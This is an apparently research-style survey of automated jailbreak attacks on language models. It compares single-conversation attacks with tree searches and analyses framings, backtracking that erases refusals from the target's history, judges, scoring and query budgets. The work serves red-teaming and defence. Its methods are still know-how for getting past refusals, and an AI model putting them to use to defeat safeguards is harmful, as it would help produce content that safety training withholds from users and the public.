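# Branching and linear search in jailbreak attacks on language models

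## Refusals, framings and the two shapes of attack

Developers train large language models to decline certain requests, such as requests for help making weapons. A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that gets a model to produce content its safety training was meant to prevent. Developers and outside researchers look for jailbreaks so that they can fix the weaknesses they find. This practice is called red teaming, and much of it is now automated, with one language model writing messages to another.

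An automated search of this kind can be linear or branching. A linear attack follows a single conversation, with or without adapting each message to the previous reply. A branching search explores several related conversations and uses the results to choose which to continue. The difference matters for testing because a model that refuses throughout one conversation may comply in another that the tester never tried. However, each additional conversation requires more messages.

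### What counts as a refusal

The grading instructions in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) define a refusal simply as the assistant declining to do what the user asked. This definition covers a flat "I can't help with that", but it is harder to apply when the model lectures the user, asks what the information is for, or gives half an answer with a warning.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) uses a grading rule that follows the safety benchmark SORRY-Bench. A reply counts as compliance if it fulfils any part of the request, however many disclaimers surround it. Even a poor answer counts if it attempts the task. Refusals include replies that deflect, only lecture, or ask a clarifying question without helping.

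Any two-way scale has to count replies that fall between refusal and compliance as one or the other. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses four grades (full refusal, partial refusal, partial compliance, full compliance) and merges them into two only for its yes-or-no analysis. Below, "partial compliance" means any reply that neither refuses fully nor gives everything the user asked for. This report puts these replies in a separate category because some branching attacks use them to guide their search, and a two-way scale would lose that information.

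Models can also refuse because they do not know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) distinguishes these knowledge-based refusals from safety-based ones, and only the safety-based ones matter for jailbreaks.

The topic of a request does not decide whether a model should refuse it. For example, a model should answer a question about how fraud investigators work but refuse a request for help with a fraud. The test set in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* covers ten sensitive topics, including weapons, drugs and fraud, and each topic has requests at five levels of harm, from clearly safe educational questions to clearly harmful demands.

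Context can also affect refusals when the harmful content stays the same. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusals in ordinary conversation with refusals in settings where the model has tools, which are software it can call to carry out actions. In the tool settings, the models kept much of the information that a request was harmful, but turned it into a refusal less robustly. Much of the change appeared as soon as a tool was available, before anyone had told the model to act. The experiment did not test framings such as stories or research projects, so it does not measure how far they shift a refusal. But it suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, so a framing could weaken the refusal even when the model has recognised the harm.

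### Why research and fiction are hard to rule out

A framing is the purpose or setting that a user gives a request, such as research, fiction or a security audit. Attackers use framings too, and *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) lists fictional scenarios as one family of known jailbreak techniques. The obvious remedy would be to refuse sensitive requests that come with such a framing.

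Crime novelists, historians of terrorism, toxicology lecturers and people who secure computer systems describe their purposes in the same words an attacker would borrow. Most people who use these framings are probably honest. This is inferred rather than measured, but the inference is fairly strong because these are ordinary occupations and jailbreaking is not. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a thousand sensitive requests with a fictional setting comes from someone who means harm. A rule that refuses all such requests turns away 999 honest people to stop one attacker, who can then try a different framing.

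A better filter would judge requests by the user's intent. *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, takes roughly this position. It holds that handling harmful content should not in itself count as an attack if the task and the intent behind it are benign, and that the model should recognise the true intent. But as *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) points out, technical safeguards have no access to user intent. They have only the user's account of it, and an attacker can easily give the same account as a novelist.

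Training a model to be warier of fiction is also likely to produce more false refusals, in which the model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) belongs to a line of work on this problem. *DUAL-Bench* favours "safe completion", a compromise between direct compliance and blanket refusal. This is a sensible default for honest users, but a well-behaved model will then often give a partial answer where it might have refused, and an attacker can also learn something from that answer.

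### Target, attacker, judge and budget

Suppose a library runs a chatbot that should never reveal the endings of detective novels, and a tester wants to know how well it follows that rule. The chatbot is the target model. The tester uses a second model, the attacker model, to write messages meant to get an ending out of the target. A judge, which can be a third model or a person, reads the replies and decides whether they reveal an ending.

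The test covers 20 novels, each a separate goal, and the attacker model has a query budget of 12 messages to the chatbot per novel. If the judge records at least one success for 5 of the 20 novels, the attack success rate (ASR) is 25%. The attacker model might try different framings of the same request, such as claiming to be preparing an essay on the genre, writing a parody, or checking the chatbot for leaks.

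Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, define the task formally: find a prompt *P* such that JUDGE(*P*, *R*) = 1, where *R* is the target's reply to *P*. Whether an attack counts as a success therefore depends on the judge. They compared six candidate judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 pairs of prompts and replies. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators on 88% of the pairs. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, agreed on 76%; it raised few false alarms (7%) but missed 47% of what the annotators called jailbreaks. They chose Llama Guard anyway, partly because anyone can rerun it and partly because they preferred to undercount. Their attack success rates are therefore conservative, while those in other papers may not be.

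The success rate also depends on how many attempts are made at each goal. Pavlova and colleagues report ASR@k, the share of goals for which at least one of *k* fresh conversations contains an unsafe reply. A larger *k* gives the attack more chances at each goal, so ASR@10 and ASR@1 are different quantities even when papers label both "ASR".

The query budget also leaves things out. It counts messages to the target, and a search that drafts many messages, discards most of them and sends a few will look cheap by this measure, although the drafting and the judging cost money too. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, work with a wider "resource budget" that limits turns, retries, interactions with the target and the number of strategies the attacker may sample. (A turn is one message to the target together with its reply.)

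### Retry, restart and backtrack

With 12 messages for a single novel, the simplest linear attack uses all of them in one conversation. If the chatbot declines at the fourth message, the attacker model can carry on regardless, or it can retry, restart or backtrack, three options that people easily confuse. Retrying means rewording the current turn. Restarting means opening a new conversation. Backtracking means returning to an earlier turn, perhaps the second, and continuing from there in another direction.

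Restarts, backtracks and retries differ in how much of the earlier conversation stays in the target's context. A restart leaves none of it, and a backtrack leaves only the turns before the point of return. A retry usually leaves the refusal in place, but if the interface lets users edit a sent message, the new wording replaces the old and the retry amounts to a backtrack of one step. The attacker model can keep the full history in all three cases.

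The literature does not distinguish these terms consistently. Zhang and colleagues describe four possible actions after each reply (advance, retry, restart, terminate), but their "restart" includes rolling back to any earlier turn, so it covers both restart and backtrack as defined here.

### From single prompts to trees of conversations

The methods that established the two shapes date from 2023 to 2025 and targeted models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their results are dated even where their designs are still in use. In October 2023 Chao and colleagues introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model repeatedly refines one prompt using the target's replies. Two months later Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) extended this approach to a tree in *Tree of Attacks*. Their method, TAP, has the attacker model write several variations at each step (the number of variations is the branching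 factor) and drops the unpromising ones, which is called pruning. They describe PAIR as a single chain within TAP. Both methods search for one prompt that works by itself. Two methods from 2024 instead attack through conversation, following one conversation at a time. Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024), escalates gradually over many turns, and GOAT, built by Pavlova and colleagues at Meta, has an attacker model choose its next technique after each reply. Zhou and Arel (2025) combined the tree and the conversation in *Siege*, which presents a search that branches at every turn of a dialogue. They later renamed the method, and *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) also describes how it passes information between branches. According to a footnote in *Tempest*, an AI system made the main intellectual contribution.

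### Where linear ends and branching begins

The division between linear attacks, such as Crescendo and GOAT, and branching attacks, such as TAP and Tempest, is not quite clean, because the automated version of Crescendo routinely backtracks. When the target refuses, the program keeps the refused question in the attacker's log, marked as refused, but erases it from the target's history, which then reads as one unbroken conversation. The program can backtrack only a limited number of times, and it repeats the whole procedure in several independent runs. One could fairly call each run a depth-first tree search that keeps only one branch alive.

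Crescendo shares this with other multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues broke five well-known ones into components and found that each has a rule for steering the conversation. Three of the rules respond to refusals, one to a similarity measure and one to the judge's score.

PAIR also blurs the boundary, but in a different way. It refines prompts in a single line, yet Chao and colleagues ran it as 30 parallel streams of at most three steps each, or up to 90 queries per goal. Judged by width, that search hardly looks linear. Each query was sent to the target as a new conversation, without the earlier attempts.

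In *SoK*, a systematization of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter test that disregards width. They count an attack as branching only when information from several trajectories guides exploration, selection or later decisions, where a trajectory is one conversation from its first turn to its last. Generating several independent candidates does not qualify. In their model, an attacker runs *K* trajectories at once, and information can pass between them through a strategy, which the attacker revises after seeing all the histories, and through a shared state that collects signals from every trajectory. An attack with *K* = 1 therefore cannot be branching, and one with a larger *K* is branching only if something learned in one trajectory affects the others.

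In the library example, suppose the attacker model opens four conversations about the same novel, sends three messages in each, and gives all the replies to the judge at the end. This search uses twelve messages and produces four trajectories, but it doesn't branch. If the attacker instead pauses after the first round, abandons two conversations that are making no progress, and spends their remaining messages on the other two, the search branches with the same budget. By this test, PAIR's parallel streams are independent candidates, and so are the ten fresh conversations behind an ASR@10.

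Li and colleagues also distinguish branching from session-splitting, in which the attacker divides the goal into harmless-looking pieces, submits each piece in a separate conversation and combines the answers. In a typical branching attack, every trajectory pursues the whole goal. The distinction matters for defence because it affects which conversations a monitor would have to link.

Few methods in the literature pass the strict test. Li and colleagues coded 45 multi-turn methods and, by a count of the labels in their method table, classed eight as branching, including Tempest. Crescendo and GOAT are single-trajectory. TAP is not among the 45, although they name it as the canonical case of tree search.

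Even so, borderline cases require judgement. Crescendo's log of refused questions carries information from abandoned paths that guides later choices, and one could argue that each abandoned path is a separate trajectory. Li and colleagues evidently do not count it that way. Their two reviewers, coding independently, agreed on 40 of the 45 methods before discussing the rest. One recurring disagreement was over when multiple branches amount to coordinated exploration. It seems best to treat "linear" and "branching" as regions on a scale, and to place each attack by how many alternatives it keeps open and how much the results from each alternative influence the others.

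## How a branching search responds to a refusal

When the target refuses, a branching search can send its next message in another conversation it already has open. Its choice depends on how it scores the replies and which conversations it has already dropped. A linear attack has only one conversation, which now contains the refusal.

### Nodes, expansion, scoring and pruning

The search builds a tree in which each node is a conversation up to that point, and the root is an empty conversation. To expand a node, the attacker model writes several alternative next messages. The search sends each one to the target in a separate copy of the node's conversation, and each reply creates a new node. A judge scores the replies, and the search prunes the nodes that look unpromising and expands the rest in the same way. Pruning is necessary because four alternatives per node would otherwise produce 1,024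 conversations by the fifth turn.

A node usually stores more than a transcript. In Tempest, Zhou and Arel score each reply from 0 (safe or refused) to 10 (fully harmful), and each node stores the running total for its conversation. *DAMON* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that breaks a request into a series of smaller questions. Each node records which questions the target answered, which it refused, a score, and how many times the search has visited the node.

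Branches can also share information through the attacker model. Tempest collects whatever the target revealed in any branch and uses it to write the next messages in all of them. If one branch succeeds, Tempest extracts the tactics it used and prioritizes them in the others. The target receives only the current branch's history, so its context doesn't show that a message draws on another conversation.

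Pruning is a weak form of sharing between conversations, because if the search keeps only the best few nodes, a good reply in one conversation can cause the search to drop another.

### A worked example

The scores below are invented. The branching factor is three, the search keeps the two nodes with the highest running totals at each level, and A, B and C start from three different framings.

| Node | Continues from | Score of this reply | Running total | Kept? |
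|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | root | 0 | 0 | no |
| B | root | 2 | 2 | yes |
| C | root | 3 | 3 | yes |
| B1 | B | 0 | 2 | no |
| B2 | B | 4 | 6 | yes |
| B3 | B | 1 | 3 | no |
| C1 | C | 0 | 3 | no |
| C2 | C | 0 | 3 | no |
| C3 | C | 1 | 4 | yes |

C looks best after the first turn, but two of its three continuations end in refusals and the third gains little. The search found B2, which leads after the second turn, because it kept the second-best node open. A linear attack that started with C's framing and stayed with it would not have reached B2.

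The refusal at B1 has no effect on B2, because each continues from its own copy of B.

A search that ranks nodes by their running totals is slow to abandon a conversation that began well, even after the target has stopped cooperating. The target refused outright at C1 and made a small concession at B3, yet both nodes have a total of 3 because C1's total includes points from an earlier concession. If the search ranked nodes by the latest reply alone, B3 would rank higher.

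### What a refusal changes in each kind of attack

A fixed script sends its next message as planned even after a refusal. Li and colleagues note that such scripts require few resources and are easy to reproduce but recover poorly once the target resists. An adaptive linear attack uses the refusal to write a different next message, usually in the same conversation. With independent restarts, a refusal may waste one conversation, but it does not carry over to the next. The attacker model also gets no information about the refusal, so it may make the same mistake again.

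In a tree, a refusal directly affects only one node, but published methods differ in how they treat that node. Zhou and Arel describe discarding branches that stay at a score of 0. DAMON instead expands a node by breaking up the first question the target refused, and it stops expanding a node when the target has refused nothing, even if the answers did not amount to a successful attack.

DialTree, the method in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025), takes a third approach. It discards malformed messages and conversations that have drifted off the goal. If too many remain, it keeps a random selection. It does not prune a branch because of a refusal, so readers can infer little about how an attack treats refusals from a statement that it "prunes" its tree.

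### What backtracking removes from the history

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation in its context, including its own earlier refusals. *GRAF* (2025), which describes another multi-turn attack, argues, using examples, that refusals and safety warnings in the history make further refusals more likely. If this is right, an attacker who persists in the same conversation is less likely to succeed after each refusal.

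Li and colleagues compared asking once with slightly rewording the same request after each refusal, on four models from 2024. A single direct request succeeded 34%, 43%, 12% and 5% of the time, and rewording raised these rates only to 37%, 45%, 18% and 9%. This is consistent with *GRAF*'s claim but doesn't confirm it, because small changes of wording might achieve little even with a clean history.

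Backtracking removes the refused exchange from the history that the target model receives. In the manual tests in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, the testers edited a refused question and sent it again if the chat interface allowed editing, and otherwise started a new chat. A program that uses an API usually sends the earlier messages with every request, so it can leave out the refused exchange. The provider may still have a record of that exchange.

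*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of removing a refusal from the effect of remembering it. Its method, R³, follows one conversation and backtracks often, so it is closer to Crescendo than to a tree search. An evaluator model gives each reply a risk score from 0 to 100. If the score is no higher than the best so far, the program normally removes the exchange from the target's history and records in a private summary what it tried and why it failed. About half of all attempts ended this way.

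They then tested versions of the method with parts left out against GPT-4o and a small Llama 3 model. The full method succeeded on 51.1% of goals within five runs (ASR@5). Without removal, the rate was 35.6%. With removal but no memory of the failed attempts, it was 36.1%. When the attacker model had no summary but received the evaluator's explanation of each failure, the rate was 48.3%.

Removing a refusal seems to help only if the attacker also keeps a record of it. The smaller differences, such as the one between 51.1% and 48.3%, are weak evidence because one of the two sets of goals contains only 15, so a single goal can move the average by more than three points. The drop of about 15 points is stronger evidence, though it comes from two older targets and one judge.

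A tree removes refusals automatically because each branch has its own history. Whether the branches share memory is a separate design choice. Novikova and colleagues did not test whether their result carries over from one conversation to many. If it does, a tree whose branches share no memory would lose much of the advantage.

### Why the score matters

A bare refusal gives the search little information. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals by their form, collected 144 bare refusals from GPT-4o, and 72% of them were identical. Llama 3.1 8B also relied on one fixed sentence with small variations. If three alternative messages all get the same reply, the replies don't show which message came closest to working. Newer models vary their refusals more and explain them, which in principle gives an attacker model more to learn from.

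Tempest's written description and pseudocode imply different outcomes when a target refuses every opening message. According to the description, the search drops branches whose score stays at 0, so it would run out of branches and stop. The pseudocode instead keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring branches, so the search would continue with an arbitrary selection of the tied branches.

Partial compliance helps a branching search because it breaks ties between branches' scores. If one reply scores 2 and another 4, the search can continue from the second. This works only if a higher score means the conversation is closer to success, and the evidence for that is weak.

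Novikova and colleagues checked the assumption against records of their own attacks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a conversation was two to five times as likely to succeed later once its score had risen above the bottom fifth of the scale. Further increases made little difference. They also measured how often a turn that led to later success had a higher score than one that did not. The results were 0.59 to 0.70 on HarmBench and about 0.5, the same as guessing, on the smaller set of goals. The score was useful for telling whether the target had begun to engage, but it was a poor guide to progress after that.

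Conversations that had reached the top fifth of the scale but not yet succeeded went on to succeed 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those whose best score was between 40 and 60. This is partly because R³ requires each new reply to beat the previous best score, which leaves a conversation with a very high score almost no acceptable next step. A tree that compares branches with each other would not have this particular problem, but it would still rank them by a score that is a poor predictor of which will succeed.

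A further weakness of the study, which Novikova and colleagues acknowledge, is that the same evaluator call produced both the risk score and the verdict on success. The two were sometimes inconsistent, and one reply counted as a success despite a risk score of only 35.

Scoring errors can misdirect a search. If the judge in the worked example had misread the reply at B2 as a refusal, B2's total would have been 2 instead of 6, and the search would have dropped its best conversation. The opposite error can lead the search to send more messages in a conversation that only looks harmful, and some defences are designed to cause this.

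R³ had a related problem with its memory summary. In some failed attacks, the attacker model repeatedly changed the topic, and the summary recorded the new topic as the productive direction. It kept the recent progress but lost the original goal. DialTree's check for off-topic conversations guards against this kind of drift.

The choice of judge also affects the reported results. If the same judge guides the search and decides whether it succeeded, the search will tend to find replies that the judge wrongly counts as harmful. Guo and colleagues reduce this risk by using one model to score conversations during training and another for the final evaluation. DAMON uses GPT-4o both to guide the search and to decide whether it succeeded.

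### Three kinds of search

A breadth-first search with a width limit, also called beam search, advances all its open conversations by one turn, compares them, and keeps a fixed number. Tempest and the worked example both work this way. The search always compares conversations of equal length, and the width limit keeps the amount of computation predictable. Its weakness is that it never returns to a pruned conversation. It drops node A after one message and one refusal, even if a second message there would have done better than anything under B or C.

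Monte Carlo tree search can return to nodes it has rarely visited. It repeats four steps: select a node, expand it, simulate how the conversation might continue, and pass the resulting score back up the tree. DAMON selects the child with the highest value of *E* + *ω*√(ln *N* / *n*), where *E* is the child's estimated score, *N* and *n* count visits to the parent and the child, and *ω* sets the weight on exploration. For example, if *ω* is 0.5 and the parent has had ten visits, a child with an estimate of 0.4 after nine visits gets a value of 0.65, while one with an estimate of 0.1 after a single visit gets 0.86. The search therefore tries the child with the lower estimate next. *LLaVAShield* (2025), a paper on safeguards for models that handle images and text, adopted this kind of search because a linear loop explored too little. Its search scores a node by simulating a few more turns and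 judging the last reply, so a node can score well even if its own reply was unhelpful. *MUSE* (2025) uses the same four steps for text conversations.

DialTree uses a tree only to train its attacker model. During training, the attacker model tries several messages from the same point in a conversation, which allows a controlled comparison. Each surviving path through the tree receives a reward of 1 if any reply counts as harmful and 0 otherwise, so a path with only partial concessions receives nothing. Guo and colleagues suspect that this all-or-nothing signal becomes too sparse in long conversations. In testing, the trained model followed a single conversation, so the results are evidence about a linear attack that learned from branching.

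### Variety of framing and variety of wording

Branches are useful only if they differ in ways that affect the target's response. The framings in the literature fall into broad categories: fiction, research and education, professional purposes such as security work, personas, and emotional appeals. Attack papers often list these alongside techniques such as gradual escalation, breaking a request into steps, or switching languages, which change the order, size or language of the messages and can be combined with any framing. DAMON has three strategies for breaking up a refused question, but only the fictional one is a framing in this sense.

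A search can vary its wording a great deal while keeping the same framing. In the library example from the previous section, the attacker model could use its 12 messages to send 12 versions of the claim that it is writing an essay, or three versions of each of four purposes. The wording may be equally varied in both cases, but only the second tests how the chatbot handles more than one purpose. The persistence condition in Li and colleagues' experiment was close to the first case, since it reworded the request without giving it a new setting.

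Self-BLEU, the usual measure of variety, does not capture this difference. It measures how many short sequences of words a set of texts has in common, so a lower value means more varied wording. Guo and colleagues found that Self-BLEU during training was 0.554 with one message per node, 0.221 with two, 0.160 with four and 0.269 with eight. They report that similar examples had begun to appear with eight. Moderate branching therefore produced more varied wording, but these figures do not measure how many framings the attacker model tried. Two stories can share almost no phrases, while a story and a research question about the same subject can share many.

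Li and colleagues come closer to varying the framing. They took an existing attack and increased the number of routes it took to the same goal, each through a different conversational setting. The success rate rose on all three target models and then levelled off. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to a better chance of finding one route that works. To check whether a search has covered different framings, testers would have to label the branches by purpose and count the categories, separately from any measure of wording.

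## Coverage and cost in theory

The number of queries each kind of attack makes can be calculated exactly. Calculating the share of goals an attack should reach requires assumptions about how conversations with a language model behave.

### Counting messages to the target

A linear attack of *T* turns sends *T* messages, so *n* separate attacks of that length send *nT*. A full tree search tries *b* alternatives at every node, so it sends *b* messages at the first turn, *b*² at the second, and *b* + *b*² + … + *b*<sup>*T*</sup> in all. With a branching factor of 4 and five turns, it sends 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 messages for a single goal.

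Suppose the search keeps at most five nodes after each turn. It keeps all four nodes from the first turn, and their continuations require 16 messages. From then on, five nodes with four continuations each require 20 messages a turn, so the total is 4 + 16 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 80. Li and colleagues give the general rule that the number of messages is at most the sum, over all turns, of the number of trajectories active at that turn.

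| Attack | Messages to the target | Finished five-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 5 | 1 |
| 16 separate conversations | 80 | 16 |
| Tree that keeps at most five nodes | 80 | 20 |
| Full tree | 1,364 | 1,024 |

A full tree saves messages because its conversations share their early turns. Holding 1,024 separate conversations would take 5,120 messages, almost four times as many as the tree. Pruning removes most of this saving. With the same 80 messages, the pruned tree finishes only four more conversations than restarts do, so any advantage it has must come from choosing better conversations to continue.

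These totals are upper limits. An attack that stops at its first success costs less, so measured averages are usually lower.

### Costs outside the query count

The pruned tree takes 240 model calls, because the attacker model writes 80 messages, the target model replies to each, and the judge scores every reply. Sixteen runs of a fixed script take 96 calls if the judge reads only the last reply in each run. Adaptive restarts with a judge that reads every reply also take 240, so the extra calls come from adapting and scoring. Restarts can omit both, but a tree needs scores to prune sensibly.

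Later messages also take more compute than early ones, because the target processes the whole conversation at each turn unless the provider stores the earlier computation. Without that storage, and if every turn has the same length, the target processes 276 turns of text in the pruned tree and 240 in the 16 restarts.

Tree search can also take longer than restarts, because it must score one turn before choosing where to send the next, whereas all 16 restarts can run at once. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey of tree search with language models, lists heavy computation as one of the method's two main bottlenecks and notes that the structure of the search limits parallel work. Parallel work is easier within a turn. *Go with the Winners*, which describes a general sampling strategy that copies promising runs and drops poor ones, notes that breadth-first versions suit parallel computers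 because each processor can handle one run.

### What restarts cover

Let *p* be the chance that one fresh conversation succeeds on a given goal. If *p* stays the same and the outcomes are independent, the chance that *n* conversations all fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Both conditions are plausible when neither the target nor the attacker model carries information from one conversation to the next.

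Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the formula against data from repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 HarmBench prompts, with target models from 2024 and earlier. For each individual prompt, repeated attempts succeeded at the rate the formula predicts. The attempts were altered versions of a single prompt, so the result doesn't show that whole conversations behave the same way.

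The formula applies to one goal at a time, and putting an average into it can give a badly wrong answer. For example, two sets of goals can both have an average success rate of 30% for one conversation, even if *p* is 0.3 for every goal in the first set, but 0.6 for half the goals and 0 for the rest in the second.

| Conversations per goal | *p* = 0.3 for every goal | *p* = 0.6 for half, 0 for half |
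|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |

A tester who ran one conversation per goal could not tell the two sets apart. After ten conversations per goal, restarts have succeeded on nearly every goal in the first set, and further restarts would add no successes in the second.

Real sets of goals seem to lie between these extremes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the average over all prompts rises much more slowly than the curve for any one prompt, because a few very hard prompts need many more attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the spread of *p* across goals with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of goals reached in *N* attempts is then about 1 − *C*·*N*<sup>−*α*</sup>, where *C* and *α* depend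 on the attack, the target, the judge and the set of goals. If *α* is 0.4, a value they used in a simulation, doubling the attempts reduces the number of unreached goals to 76% of what it was. Halving that number takes between five and six times as many attempts.

They also tested the obvious shortcut of measuring each goal's success rate over 100 attempts and putting it into the restart formula. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by 12.04 percentage points on average, compared with 1.66 for their own estimator, and every error the shortcut made was an underestimate. The shortcut fails on goals that rarely succeed. If a goal has a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt, 100 attempts will show no success about 90% of the time, and the shortcut then predicts that the goal will never succeed, even though 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success 63% of the time.

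The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, a model from 2025, had a lower success rate than another on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. A ranking measured at one number of attempts is therefore not a reliable guide to the ranking at another.

### What a new framing adds

A new framing adds coverage only if it reaches goals that the first one cannot. If the figures for the second set of goals above describe a single framing, ten conversations with that framing reach 50% of the goals. If the attacker instead uses five of the ten for a second framing that works on the same half, coverage stays at 50%.

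Now suppose the second framing never works on the open half but succeeds 10% of the time on the closed half. Coverage rises to 70%, but a tester who ranked framings by average success rate would have discarded the second one because its average is only 5%.

In practice it is hard to know that a goal is closed. Ten failures in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a success rate as high as 26%. If a few attempts with one framing fail and an attempt with another succeeds, the difference may be luck.

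A single strategy may also cover a wider range of attacks than expected. Zhang and colleagues compared repeated runs of one fixed strategy, with a lot of randomness in the wording, against runs that each used a different strategy from a prepared list. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within a few runs, while the list improved more gradually and ended at about the same level. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the two sets of runs also used different methods for writing messages, and random wording could have changed the setting of the conversation. Still, it is evidence against assuming that a longer list of framings gives more coverage.

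### Sharing a budget across goals

Most attack papers give every goal its own budget. A tester who has a fixed total budget and wants to reach as many goals as possible has to choose between retrying a failed goal and trying a new one. Each failure is evidence that the goal is hard. In the set where half the goals are closed, one failed conversation lowers the chance that the goal is open from 50% to 29%. The next conversation on that goal has a 17% chance of success, compared with 30% for an untried goal.

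*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) proves that the best policy is to move to a new goal after every failed attempt and return to failed goals only after trying all the others. The proof holds for any distribution of difficulty, as long as the attempts are independent. It also holds with an imperfect judge, provided the rates of missed successes and false alarms add up to less than 1. The authors tested the policy on coding, mathematics and reasoning problems, and mention safety testing only as a possible use.

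A tree search that uses 80 messages on one goal before starting the next departs from this policy. That can still be the right choice if earlier messages improve later ones, which can't happen when attempts are independent, or if the tester cares more about a few very dangerous goals than about the total.

### When to abandon a conversation

Computer scientists have studied restarts since long before language models, mostly for programs whose running time varies by chance. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) gives a simple criterion: restarting can help if, at some point, the expected time still to go is longer than the expected time of a fresh run. For conversations, let *q*(*t*) be the chance of having succeeded by turn *t*. If the attacker always restarts after turn *t*, the average number of messages up to the first success is

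(*t* − [*q*(1) + … + *q*(*t* − 1)]) / *q*(*t*).

Two hypothetical attacks show how much the best point to restart can vary. The first attack's cumulative success rate is 10% by turn 1, 14% by turn 2, 16% by turn 3, and 17% by turns 4 and 5. Restarting after every message takes 10 messages per success, while restarting after five turns takes 26. The second attack has no successes before turn 4, so it never succeeds if restarted after three turns. Its cumulative success rate is 10% by turn 4 and 30% by turn 5. Restarting after four turns takes 40 messages per success, while restarting after five takes 16.

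*GRAF* argues that a refusal in the history makes further refusals more likely. If so, many conversations resemble the first attack once the target has refused. Attacks that escalate gradually, such as Crescendo, are probably closer to the second.

A tester rarely knows *q*(*t*) in advance. A well-known schedule by Michael Luby and colleagues avoids the need to know it by slowly lengthening the runs. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) explains that, for any distribution, this schedule's expected cost is within a logarithmic factor of the best schedule's, but that badly chosen restart times can be much worse than never restarting. According to *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023), even Luby's schedule is not guaranteed to beat a single uninterrupted run. Restarts look most useful when a few runs take extremely long, and *Towards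 an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that they help in that case under mild conditions. None of these papers examined whether jailbreak conversations follow this pattern.

### When a tree should beat restarts

A tree has an advantage when good openings are rare, a good opening is useful for many continuations, and the judge can recognise one. Suppose an opening takes four turns and one opening in five is good. A final message succeeds one time in five after a good opening and never after a bad one. A complete conversation then succeeds 4% of the time, and 16 restarts, which use 80 messages, have a 48% chance of at least one success.

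A search could instead use the 80 messages to play out 15 openings (60 messages), have a judge pick the most promising, and try 20 final messages from there. If the judge always picks a good opening when there is one, the search succeeds 95% of the time. If the judge does no better than picking at random, the search succeeds 20% of the time, far less often than restarts do. To match restarts, the judge has to pick a good opening about half the time.

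Keeping several openings makes the search less dependent on the score. At the extreme, sending one final message from each of the 15 openings gives a 46% chance of success regardless of the score and uses 75 messages in total, but this is equivalent to 15 restarts. The best width for a tree therefore depends partly on how far the scores can be trusted.

The example assumes that openings are simply good or bad and that the 20 final messages succeed or fail independently of each other. Both assumptions may be false for language models. Li and colleagues looked for a branching attack whose parts they could vary one at a time and found none suitable, so they discuss branching attacks without testing them.

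### When restarts should beat a tree

The final messages are unlikely to be fully independent, because they share a history. The pruned tree's 20 finished conversations descend from at most five nodes at the fourth turn, and all 20 may share the same first message. This also happens in the older sampling methods. *Substochastic Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2017) describes a search in which a walker that reaches a dead end jumps to a position another walker already holds. The number of walkers stays constant, but more and more of them share the same past. If that past contains a mistake, they can all fail because of it, whereas a fresh conversation starts without it.

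*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) shows this effect in ordinary text generation. The experiment returned a language model to points just before it was known to make an error. The model's completions were correct 33% of the time when it continued from there, 37% when it first went back one position, and 79% when it went back eight. The problem often began well before the visible error. If conversations are similar, returning once to a much earlier turn may achieve more than rewording the request several times at the point of refusal.

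Misleading scores are a second reason to prefer restarts. In mathematics, *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search guided by scores for each step used more computation but did no better than generating many complete solutions and choosing the one with the best score. Methods that relied on the score at every step did significantly worse. The scores were most reliable for finished solutions and useful but unreliable for unfinished ones. This fits Novikova and colleagues' finding that a risk score can show whether a target has begun to engage but is a poor guide after that.

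*When LLM Meets Tree Search* warns that more search can lower accuracy because the scores are imperfect. This risk applies only partly to jailbreak search. A system that solves mathematics problems has to submit one answer, and a larger search gives it more chances to find a wrong answer with a high score. A jailbreak search needs only one success anywhere in the tree, so bad scores can waste messages but cannot undo an earlier success.

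*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) shows that small errors in step scores can grow as generation proceeds, and proves that a form of backtracking can limit this growth. The proof assumes a specific model of the errors, which the errors of jailbreak judges may not fit.

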